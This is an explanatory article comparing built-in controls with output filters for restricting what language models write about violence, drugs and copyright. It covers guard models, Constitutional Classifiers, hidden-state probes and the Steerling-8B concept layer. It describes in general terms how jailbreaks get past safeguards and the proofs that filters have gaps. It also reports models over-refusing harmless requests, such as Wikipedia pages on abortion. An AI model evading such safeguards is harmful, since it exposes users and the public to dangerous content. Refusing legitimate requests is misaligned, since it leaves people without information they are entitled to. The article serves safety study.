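# Restricting what language models write about violence, drugs and copyrighted text: built-in controls compared with output filters

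## Where a model's output can be restricted, and how success is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on text from much of the public web, so a model can produce instructions for an attack, a recipe for an illegal drug or a long passage from a copyrighted novel. A developer who wants to prevent this has two broad options. An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or changes text after the model has generated it; many systems also screen the user's request. A built-in control is part of the model itself and works through its training data, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), structure or internal activity as it writes.

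In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that Julius Adebayo, chief executive of the start-up Guide Labs, had argued for built-in control. He said that models people can interpret would let their builders block copyrighted material and better control what the models write about violence and drug abuse. That month Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concepts that users can turn up or down. A concept is a human-readable subject or trait, such as drug use, with its own direction or unit inside the model. The launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents this kind of control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

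The reasoning behind the claim appeared earlier in *Interpretable Intelligence*, where Adebayo (2024) objected to training a model first and working out afterwards what happens inside it. Ordinary training puts no limit on how a model arranges its knowledge, so one concept may have several representations, and a tool that looks for the concept cannot identify which one matters. The essay, which Adebayo revised in March 2026, shows fifteen methods for explaining an image model's decisions applied to a model with a randomised last layer, and the explanations still look plausible. This is a fair reason to distrust controls that depend on finding a concept in a finished model, but a much weaker reason to distrust output filters, which don't depend on understanding how the model works inside.

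Guide Labs also treats weapons and self-harm differently from copyright in its own publications. For weapons and self-harm, its post *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes suppressing concepts while the model writes. For copyright, the post describes how a developer can look up the training documents nearest to a passage that the model has reproduced closely. This may help a rights holder, but it happens only after the model has written the copy.

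### How a model arrives at its next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives a probability to each possible next word. In its example, the model gets the phrase "so long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these words, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. A full answer may take hundreds of rounds.

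Within a round, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the list for one position takes in information from the positions before it. A hidden state is the list of numbers by which the model represents a token and its context at a given layer. From the last hidden state the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: the score that token has before the program turns scores into probabilities. In the notation that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, the logit of a token y is essentially

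ℓ(y) = h · W(y)

where h is the last hidden state and W(y) is an equally long list of weights that belongs to y. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. *Transformers*, a chapter from the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the remaining steps. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the program draws a token from them.

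Until the model draws its next word, there is no new text to check. At that point, a subject such as poisoning exists only as a pattern in the hidden states that raises or lowers the scores of many words at once.

### Five points of control

A developer can intervene at five points in this process. "Architectural control" means only a built-in control in which the model has a part whose purpose is suppression or removal.

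| Point | What the developer does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves documents out | Built in, not architectural |
| Weights and modules | Trains the model to refuse, makes it unlearn a subject, or removes a module | Built in; architectural only with removable modules |
| Hidden states | Turns a concept down during writing | Built in; architectural only with a layer made for the purpose |
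| Choice of the next token | Lowers or deletes the scores of some tokens | External |
| Finished text | Checks a passage, then blocks or changes it | External |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of research on AI risks and safeguards, rates filtering training data as effective against some unwanted capabilities. Filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The main difficulty is sorting billions of web pages. Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers for toxic text often flag harmless writing in African American English, and that models trained on the filtered text are worse at detecting toxicity. Filtering also affects all users alike, so if a developer leaves out the chemistry of opioids, an emergency doctor can't get it from the model either.

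Many chatbot refusals come from refusal training, which changes the weights of a model that has already learned the subject. Developers do much of this in a stage called preference alignment, where each request in the training data is paired with two answers. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer calls embezzlement a felony and declines, while the rejected answer starts with fake expense reports. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. Which answer is preferred depends on the company's policy, which some companies publish. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises that company's rules around five values, including harm minimization.

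Refusal training does not delete what the model learned about embezzlement, and an unusual prompt may still bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes requests in Morse code, requests in languages with little training text, such as Swahili, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers add known attacks to the training data, and many current models resist most of the methods the report lists, but attackers keep finding new ones. Refusal training is a built-in control because the restriction is copied along with the model's weights. It is not architectural, because the developer has not made a separate part of the model to hold either the refusals or the knowledge.

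Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The same review finds that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile and can damage other abilities. A developer can also assign a group of weights, called a module, to one kind of data and remove the module after training. The developer has to plan this architectural control before training begins.

Steering means changing hidden states while the model writes, to push its text toward or away from a concept. In the simplest version the developer subtracts some multiple α of the concept's direction v from the hidden state. If the edit falls on the last hidden state, its effect on the logits follows directly:

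(h − αv) · W(y) = ℓ(y) − α (v · W(y))

Suppressing a concept at the final layer lowers each token's score in proportion to how far the token's weights point in the concept's direction. Suppressing a drug concept could therefore lower the scores of a drug's chemical name, its street names and the word "dose" together, while a list of forbidden words covers them all only if someone has thought to include each one. It could also lower those scores in a pharmacist's answer. The effect of an edit at an earlier layer is harder to predict because the edit passes through the remaining layers first. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by finding a concept's direction after training, so steering counts as architectural only if the model has a layer for it.

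A developer can restrict output when the next token is chosen, after the model has scored the candidates. *Transformers* describes a common procedure, top-k sampling, in which the program keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. A blocklist works the same way, except that it discards the tokens the developer has forbidden. If a developer forbids "all" in the example above, the probabilities of the other three words rise to about 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14, and the sentence continues with one of them. The model may therefore still express the same meaning in other words.

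A filter on finished text can take a whole passage into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computation and some attacks get past them. A filter also checks only the text that passes through it, so anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without the filter.

Some controls are partly built-in and partly external. A classifier can read the model's hidden states instead of its words and then block the answer. Such a classifier is best thought of as an output filter because it doesn't change the model's computation, and the review groups monitors of this type with content filters, among the external safeguards. A system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's request, comes from outside the model but works only because training has made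 the model follow instructions.

### Restricting a subject and restricting a text

Whether a passage about violence or drugs is acceptable depends on what it is for. A novelist may want a chapter in which a gunman enters a crowded station, while another user may want a plan for attacking a particular station at its busiest hour. A person whose friend has taken too many opioid pills needs to know the signs of an overdose and what to do before the ambulance comes, while someone else asks for a synthesis route to the same opioid. The two requests in each pair share much of their vocabulary. A control that refused every request about violence or drugs would also block the novelist and the worried friend.

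*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarizes an earlier version of OpenAI's rules. Those rules class gore as sensitive content, which the model may produce in suitable contexts. They are stricter about hazardous information, but the model may still transform material that the user supplies, for instance by translating it. A separate rule covers respect for creators' rights.

A single request may also not reveal the user's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two conversations about old cars. In one, the user asks how to reach the ignition switch, and in the other, which wires must touch to start the engine. Either conversation could come from a hobbyist, but together they explain how to steal a car. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has little evidence of that purpose, and neither does a built-in control, since the model's hidden states represent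 the same innocent question.

These features limit what we can learn from tests on other subjects. Researchers often use virology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which is a fairly compact field with its own papers and terms. Violence appears throughout history, news, scripture and fiction, so there is no comparable body of documents to set aside. A method that cleanly removes virology may therefore do far worse on violence.

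Copyright poses a different problem because it protects a particular expression and leaves the facts and ideas free. A model may state when a politician was born, which offices she held and why she resigned, even if it learned all this from a recent biography, but it may not reproduce the biography's third chapter without permission or a legal exception. The subject is the same in both cases, so a control that suppresses the subject blocks the lawful answer, and it may still let through a copied passage about something else. A copyright control instead needs to check how closely the words match the source, including in translations and very close paraphrases, which can also infringe. Purpose can still matter, since a legal exception may let a reviewer quote a few lines. A licence or an expired copyright can make a whole book free to reproduce.

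A model can reproduce a long passage only if the passage is in its prompt or the model has memorized it, meaning that its weights store the training text well enough to reproduce it word for word or nearly so. A copyright control can therefore target either memorization or copying, and success against one does not guarantee success against the other.

### Measures of success

**Attack success rate** is the share of test prompts seeking harmful content that get the model to produce it. The rate depends on how hard the testers try and on who judges the answers. In Guide Labs' example of a harmful output, a model asked for household materials for an explosive lists tin foil, clothespins and bottle caps, among other things, and adds that the items must go together in the right way. A judge who counts willingness to help would score that as a successful attack, but one who counts only usable help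 might not. Rates measured with different prompts or judges are therefore not directly comparable.

A **false refusal** occurs when a model refuses a harmless request or a filter blocks one. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of false refusals. Even a small percentage of false refusals matters because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 seeks harmful content and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.

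**Loss of general ability** is the damage a control does to the model's performance outside the restricted subject. Researchers compare scores on standard tests before and after adding the control, or measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, using the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a control cuts the probability of a correct word from 0.44 to 0.22, the loss on that word rises from 0.82 to 1.51. Researchers can measure this loss separately on the restricted subject, where they want it to rise, and on neighbouring subjects, where they do not. Readability also matters, and *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a moderation system that has to suppress toxicity and keep the text fluent.

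**Resistance to relearning** shows whether knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Researchers train the model further on the removed material and record how fast the knowledge returns. If a few hundred examples bring it back, the weights probably still held most of it. The natural comparison is a model that never had the material and must learn it from scratch. The test matters most for models with public weights, which anyone with the equipment can train further. It doesn't apply to output filters, because they don't remove knowledge from the model.

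**Overlap with a protected text** is the usual measure for copyright. Suppose a protected text reads "The harbour lights went out one by one before dawn" and a model writes "The harbour lights went out one after another before dawn". The longest unbroken run of shared words is six, and eight of the ten original words reappear in order. "Before sunrise, each lamp in the port died in turn" describes the same event, but its longest shared run is one word. Researchers typically give a model the opening of a book passage and measure the overlap between what it writes next and the original. The results depend heavily on the minimum run length counted. A minimum of 50 words will miss a page on which the model has changed every fortieth word, while a minimum of five will flag stock phrases that no one owns.

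## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers for violence and drug content

A guard model is an output filter that is a language model, usually smaller than the model it protects. It labels a conversation safe or unsafe. Meta has published a family of these models, called Llama Guard, since 2023. Anyone can download them, and their written categories show which content about violence and drugs such a filter labels unsafe.

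The developer puts a list of forbidden categories and then the conversation into the guard's prompt. The guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers can reword the categories or add new ones without retraining the guard.

Meta's default list has fourteen categories. "Violent Crimes" covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as murder, kidnapping, terrorism and cruelty to animals. On a plain reading, the category allows a novelist's chapter about a gunman, because the chapter helps nobody commit a crime. No category covers graphic violence, so the maker of a children's reading app would have to write one.

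Drugs have no category of their own either. They fall under "Non-Violent Crimes", along with fraud and theft. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, gives "creating or using regulated substances" as examples of drug crimes, while the prompt documentation gives "creating or trafficking narcotics". Harm reduction advice, which makes drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway, might count as enabling a crime under the first wording but probably not under the second. It could also fall under "Specialized Advice", which includes medical advice and any assurance that a dangerous activity is safe.

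### How well guard models recognise violence and drugs

The first Llama Guard had a separate category for regulated or controlled substances, so Meta could score it on drug content. For *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for evaluation. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A higher threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds.

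Llama Guard scored 0.944 for prompts and 0.922 for answers on drugs, and 0.857 and 0.835 on violence and hate, which shared a category. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.666 and 0.725 on violence and hate. It scored below 0.1 on drugs, but it had no drug category, so that result is a poor measure of its quality. Llama Guard also had the advantage of being tested against its own rules. Its overall score for prompts was 0.945 on Meta's test set, 0.847 on OpenAI's and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

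Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised the guard's score on OpenAI's test set only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847. Also adding a few examples per category to the prompt raised it to 0.872. A developer who wants to exempt overdose advice can therefore write the exemption quickly, but has to test whether the guard applies it.

In the model card for Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, Meta reports only an average over thirteen categories, with no separate figures for violent crimes or drug crimes. The guard catches 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it catches 43% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones.

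The closest evidence comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which tested Llama Guard 3 on requests for help with cyberattacks, a subject in the same category as drug crimes. When the classifier screened both prompts and answers, harmful responses fell by 50.4% for one Llama 3 model and 53.9% for another. It wrongly blocked 2% of borderline but acceptable requests when it screened only answers, and 10% when it screened prompts as well. A prompt filter blocks a request before the model can answer it safely. For example, it may block a question about what happens when people mix sedatives and alcohol because the question looks like a plan, even if the model would have answered with a warning.

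Several developers now offer competing classifiers. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for specialised fields, describes two of them: ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and WildGuard, which also detects whether the model has refused. One of the newest is the guard in *PGuard* (November 2026), which checks text while the model is still writing. On everyday harmless text, its variants block 3.69% to 5.05% of queries and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers. Both versions of Qwen3Guard, a competing guard, block more queries. On two collections of harmless prompts designed to provoke false refusals, the best PGuard variant blocks 6.12% of queries, while SIREN, another rival, blocks 22.41%. These averages cover many subjects, so they do not show how often a guard blocks a crime story or a question about medication.

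### Why most blocks can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with low error rates can block more harmless chats than harmful ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 chats, 1,000 seek forbidden drug instructions. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest blocks 950 harmful chats and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the chats it blocks are harmful.

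In general, if b is the share of chats that seek forbidden content, r the filter's recall and f the share of harmless chats that it wrongly flags, then

share of blocks that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When the share of harmful chats (b) is very small, the false-positive rate (f) matters far more than recall (r). If the filter in the example wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless chats, it would block about 500 of them, and 66% of all the chats it blocked would be harmful. If it wrongly flagged 2.32%, the lowest rate at which PGuard blocks everyday answers, it would block about 23,000 harmless chats, and only 4% of all the chats it blocked would be harmful. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would block only 50 more harmful chats.

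### Constitutional Classifiers: from written rules to a filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of a filter against determined attackers. The tests all concern knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they bear on violence and drugs only indirectly. They focus on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

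*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The training examples were based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. Its rules for chemical weapons permit listing common medications and explaining school chemistry, but forbid helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples to produce more, added known kinds of attack, and mixed in a large pool of harmless text. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

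The answer classifier works while the model writes. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. To train it, the researchers gave every opening stretch of an answer the label of the whole. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the main part of the training loss is

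L = Σ BCE(y, p(t)), for t = 1, …, T

where p(t) is the estimate after t tokens and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced p(t) with the highest estimate so far. In use, one high estimate ends the answer for good, so a calm final paragraph shouldn't cancel an alarming one in the middle.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype, which they invited people to attack for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and none got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for it to be usable as a product.

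The second version guarded only against chemical weapons and had many more permitted categories. In automated tests with new attacks, a Claude model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers in 86% of cases, and the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant change. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a public challenge later found one universal jailbreak.

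The team also compared a built-in control directly with an output filter. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, a model with no safety training had an attack success rate of about 16%. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the target questions, and the prototype's heavy refusals made its task easier. Even so, the gap between refusal training and the classifiers matters for Guide Labs' claim. The company offers concept control as a replacement for safety training examples, but a built-in control could easily beat refusal training and still do worse than a filter.

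### The 2026 version and its use of hidden states

The original classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, which cost 50% more to run.

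To reduce compute, the team put a classifier that needs little of it in front of one that needs more. The first checks everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, and only the second can block an answer. Because harmful chats are rare, a first stage that flags one chat in twenty will be wrong nearly every time, but the user notices nothing unless the second stage blocks the answer.

In the final system the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the hidden states of the protected model. At each token, the probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one long list ψ and computes

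p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already calculated the hidden states in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small external classifier.

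The probe needed a different training method. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about solvents, and only one of them goes on to describe a weapon. If every token carries the label of the whole answer, training pushes the estimate for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore gave each token a weight in the loss:

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ), summed over all positions s

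Here z(t) is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that score as harmless count for little, so the probe can rate the solvent paragraph as safe without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer brings a large penalty. The averaging prevents a single odd word from ending an answer.

When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The table compares the designs.

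| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation required and has an 87% lower refusal rate than before, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Against the older design in the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less. The robustness figures also rest on very few vulnerabilities, with one found in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage system without a probe. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version,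 although experts outside the reward programme had found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These results may carry over better to drugs than to violence. A recipe for an illegal drug resembles one for a chemical weapon, since both list particular substances and steps, so a filter trained on suitable rules may well catch both. Violence is harder to describe in a rule because so much permitted text contains it. Wider rules also seem to block more harmless text. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The chemical-weapons classifiers also increased false refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a drug classifier might wrongly block questions from pharmacists and their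 patients.

### Harmless text that gets blocked

The best evidence on violence comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages about public issues through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier developers can use as a filter. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, and 81.5% of the flags were for violence. The flagged pages included a biography that mentioned a fatal car accident, an account of human rights violations in Turkmenistan, and summaries of films and police dramas. In its description of the endpoint, OpenAI says that neutral depictions of violence in context are acceptable, so many of these flags were errors by the company's own standard.

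In the same audit, Dai and colleagues asked language models to repeat the pages, which shows how built-in refusals behave on identical text. GPT-5 refused 1.2% and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, though most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. The models also mistook some encyclopedia entries on medical topics for dangerous advice. In September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse the pages "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", citing detailed medical instructions and dosages. GPT-4.1 refused the history page all hundred times that the researchers sent it.

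Written rules don't fully prevent classifiers from blocking harmless text. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models given explicit criteria for what to block sometimes fell back on broad safety heuristics. Some models blocked requests merely because they mentioned a harmful procedure, and models also flagged harmless text about events. A question about what to do after an overdose could be blocked for similar reasons, since it names the drug, the amount and the danger.

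*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) found that ChatGPT failed more than half of a set of harmless science questions that needed numbers in the answer, including one about the strength of steel. Its images were often correct while the text lacked the details, which suggests that something removed them after the model wrote them. This is an inference from the outputs alone, and the questions did not concern violence or drugs. There is even less evidence on harm-reduction advice, so developers who serve drug users or clinics would need to test it themselves.

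### The argument that weaker filters cannot catch everything

Some researchers argue that the trouble with filters goes deeper than poor training. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from four premises:

1. The filter is meant to judge what a text means, whatever words it uses.
2. If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the recipient can decode.
3. The model can write its answer in any code that the user describes.
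4. The filter cannot tell which codes the user is able to read.

For any harmless sentence, such as a remark about the weather, some code turns a forbidden text into that sentence, and the user may know the code. Since any sentence could therefore carry forbidden text, the filter must either block every sentence or permit them all.

The argument is valid, but it requires a filter to be certain. A user who wants a coded answer normally has to tell the model about the code, so a filter that also examines the request has some evidence to use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof covers only the screening of answers and that real models may not follow such instructions reliably. They also leave aside filters that use hidden states. For requests, they rely on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. They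 note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. It also does not apply to a plain request for a drug recipe, which is not a program.

A user can also get around both classifiers and built-in controls by collecting the harmless parts of a harmful text in separate conversations, as in the earlier example of the old cars.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main argument on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model behind it. It too has premises that one can examine separately:

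1. The prompt filter runs much faster than the model. If it were equally powerful, the developer could use it in place of the model.
2. The filter's builders can question the model freely, but the filter has no full access to its weights and structure.
3. The filter has to let harmless prompts through, and these are very varied.
4. There are "time-lock puzzles", messages that are quick to lock but that nobody can read without a set amount of computation.
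5. The model can do this computation and will obey the message inside.

Some models therefore have harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way and concede that it may be contrived, so the theorem does not show that any particular chatbot has the weakness. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) offers some practical support, reporting that researchers inspired by the theory got forbidden answers past the filters of Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

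Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The limit applies only where harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They write that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A drug recipe in plain language is much closer to the easy case.

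These proofs show that outside filters have gaps, but they do not show that a control inside the model has none. Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the work began with the question of whether one can align a model from outside without understanding how it works inside, and the magazine reports his answer as a firm no. However, Anthropic's probe is a filter that uses the model's internal activity without changing the model, so it falls outside the second premise. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The agency includes a model's own refusal mechanisms among the things attackers can get around.

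Vassilev advises making attacks require more resources than attackers have, by constantly searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Glukhov and colleagues agree that detection can make a bypass harder. In Anthropic's tests of the older design, attackers who found a way to get all eight questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model would give needed 27 hours on average, by their own estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks on a test of graduate-level science, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

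The effort of bypassing safeguards may deter someone who needs dozens of correct steps for a weapon more than someone who wants a single drug recipe. Less effort is needed once an attacker shares a method, so the defender has to respond quickly. An external filter has an advantage because the company can update it without retraining the model.

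## Steerling-8B, a model built to expose and suppress its own concepts

Steerling-8B offers another way to change a restriction without retraining, using a layer of concepts inside the model. Guide Labs placed this layer between the model's ordinary layers and its scores for the next word. The company's tests show that the layer can change what the model writes about, but there is much less evidence that it can block harmful answers without also blocking harmless ones.

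### From concept bottlenecks to Atlas

The design comes from the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. Such a model first scores concepts that people understand, then computes its answer from those scores alone. For example, a classifier might predict whether a wild mushroom is edible from scores for its cap shape, gill colour and smell. If the smell score is wrong, a person can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues adapted the idea to models that generate content. No list of labelled concepts covers everything, so they added a second channel for whatever the labels miss.

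A bottleneck needs training data with a label for each concept. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable library for a language model, so they built Atlas, a system that labels training text. A language model first tagged 44 million passages, usually about 150 tokens long, which produced around 14 million different tags. Software then sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" shared a cluster. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The resulting library has 33,732 entries. Most are subjects, but about 80 describe tone and eight cover categories relevant to AI alignment. Finally, the team trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it over 11 billion passages.

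The labels are rough. A language model rated how well they fitted passages that the labelling model had not seen in training, and the average was 2.94, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. Each label covers a whole passage, so it doesn't show which words express the concept. A missing label also doesn't mean the concept is absent. If Atlas fails to label a forum post that refers to heroin only by a street name, that post gives Steerling-8B no signal linking the street name to the drug.

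Because a language model wrote the names, Madsen and colleagues checked whether people would recognise the concepts. They sampled 100 concepts and listed the words that occur unusually often in passages with each label. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated how well names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar concepts.

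This is good evidence that the names fit the word lists, at least when the list is coherent. The study did not test whether the trained model uses each concept in the way its name suggests. A sample of 100 also can't establish that any particular concept is named correctly, which matters to a developer who wants to suppress a single drug.

### How the model splits a hidden state

Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary layers, which produce a hidden state h for each position in the text. In most language models the logits come straight from h. Here the concept layer first divides h into three parts:

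h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, comes from the Atlas concepts. The model gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the concept's direction, and adds up the results. The unknown part, u, works the same way with 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model forms during training. The residual, ε, is what remains.

The logit of a token y is then the sum of three contributions:

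ℓ(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

The known part divides further into one contribution per concept. If a drug concept has an activation of 0.5 and the dot product of its direction with the weights for "heroin" is 3, the concept adds 1.5 to the logit of "heroin". In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position, so a person could read the whole list of contributions.

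This sum is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but so is the sum for any other division of h, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The sum shows how much each concept adds to a token's score, but not whether the concept means what its name suggests or whether most of the relevant knowledge sits in the parts without names.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which a layer rebuilt the hidden state from known and unknown concepts alone. The team later compared the two designs in a smaller model, and the one without a residual predicted text worse throughout training. It scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, while the one with a residual scored 0.36. The team kept the residual and trained the model to rely on it as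 little as possible.

Unlike the models described so far, Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks instead of always adding the next word. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the one it is most confident about. Steering changes the hidden states only at positions that are still masked.

### The four training losses

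Guide Labs trains the ordinary layers and the concept layer together. The total loss has four parts:

- **Language modelling loss** penalises wrong predictions of the masked words. The model makes these predictions from the output of the concept layer.
- **Concept loss** penalises disagreement with the Atlas labels.
- **Reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave out of the hidden state.
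- **Independence loss** penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not store the same information twice.

Each concept label covers a whole passage, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in it. The program calculates this probability from the activations at the individual tokens. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One clear mention of the concept is therefore enough for the passage to match its label.

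Early in training, the model's own activations are unreliable, so the program often replaces them with the correct labels. This also reduces the tendency of an activation to carry information beyond its label. The program later withdraws the labels because they aren't available when the model is in use.

These losses did not make the model reliably steerable. When Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the hidden states late in the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem they associated with rarer concepts. They attributed this to the lack of such edits during training. In the next stage, they therefore trained the model with added directions and rewarded it for activating the matching concept and writing its typical words. The rewards covered only adding concepts, so the model got no comparable training in having them turned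 down.

### How suppression works

Madsen and colleagues combine two edits to suppress a concept. In one, the program subtracts a multiple of the concept's direction from the hidden states at every masked position, from a chosen layer onward. The program adjusts this multiple for each concept because some concepts affect the logits more strongly than others.

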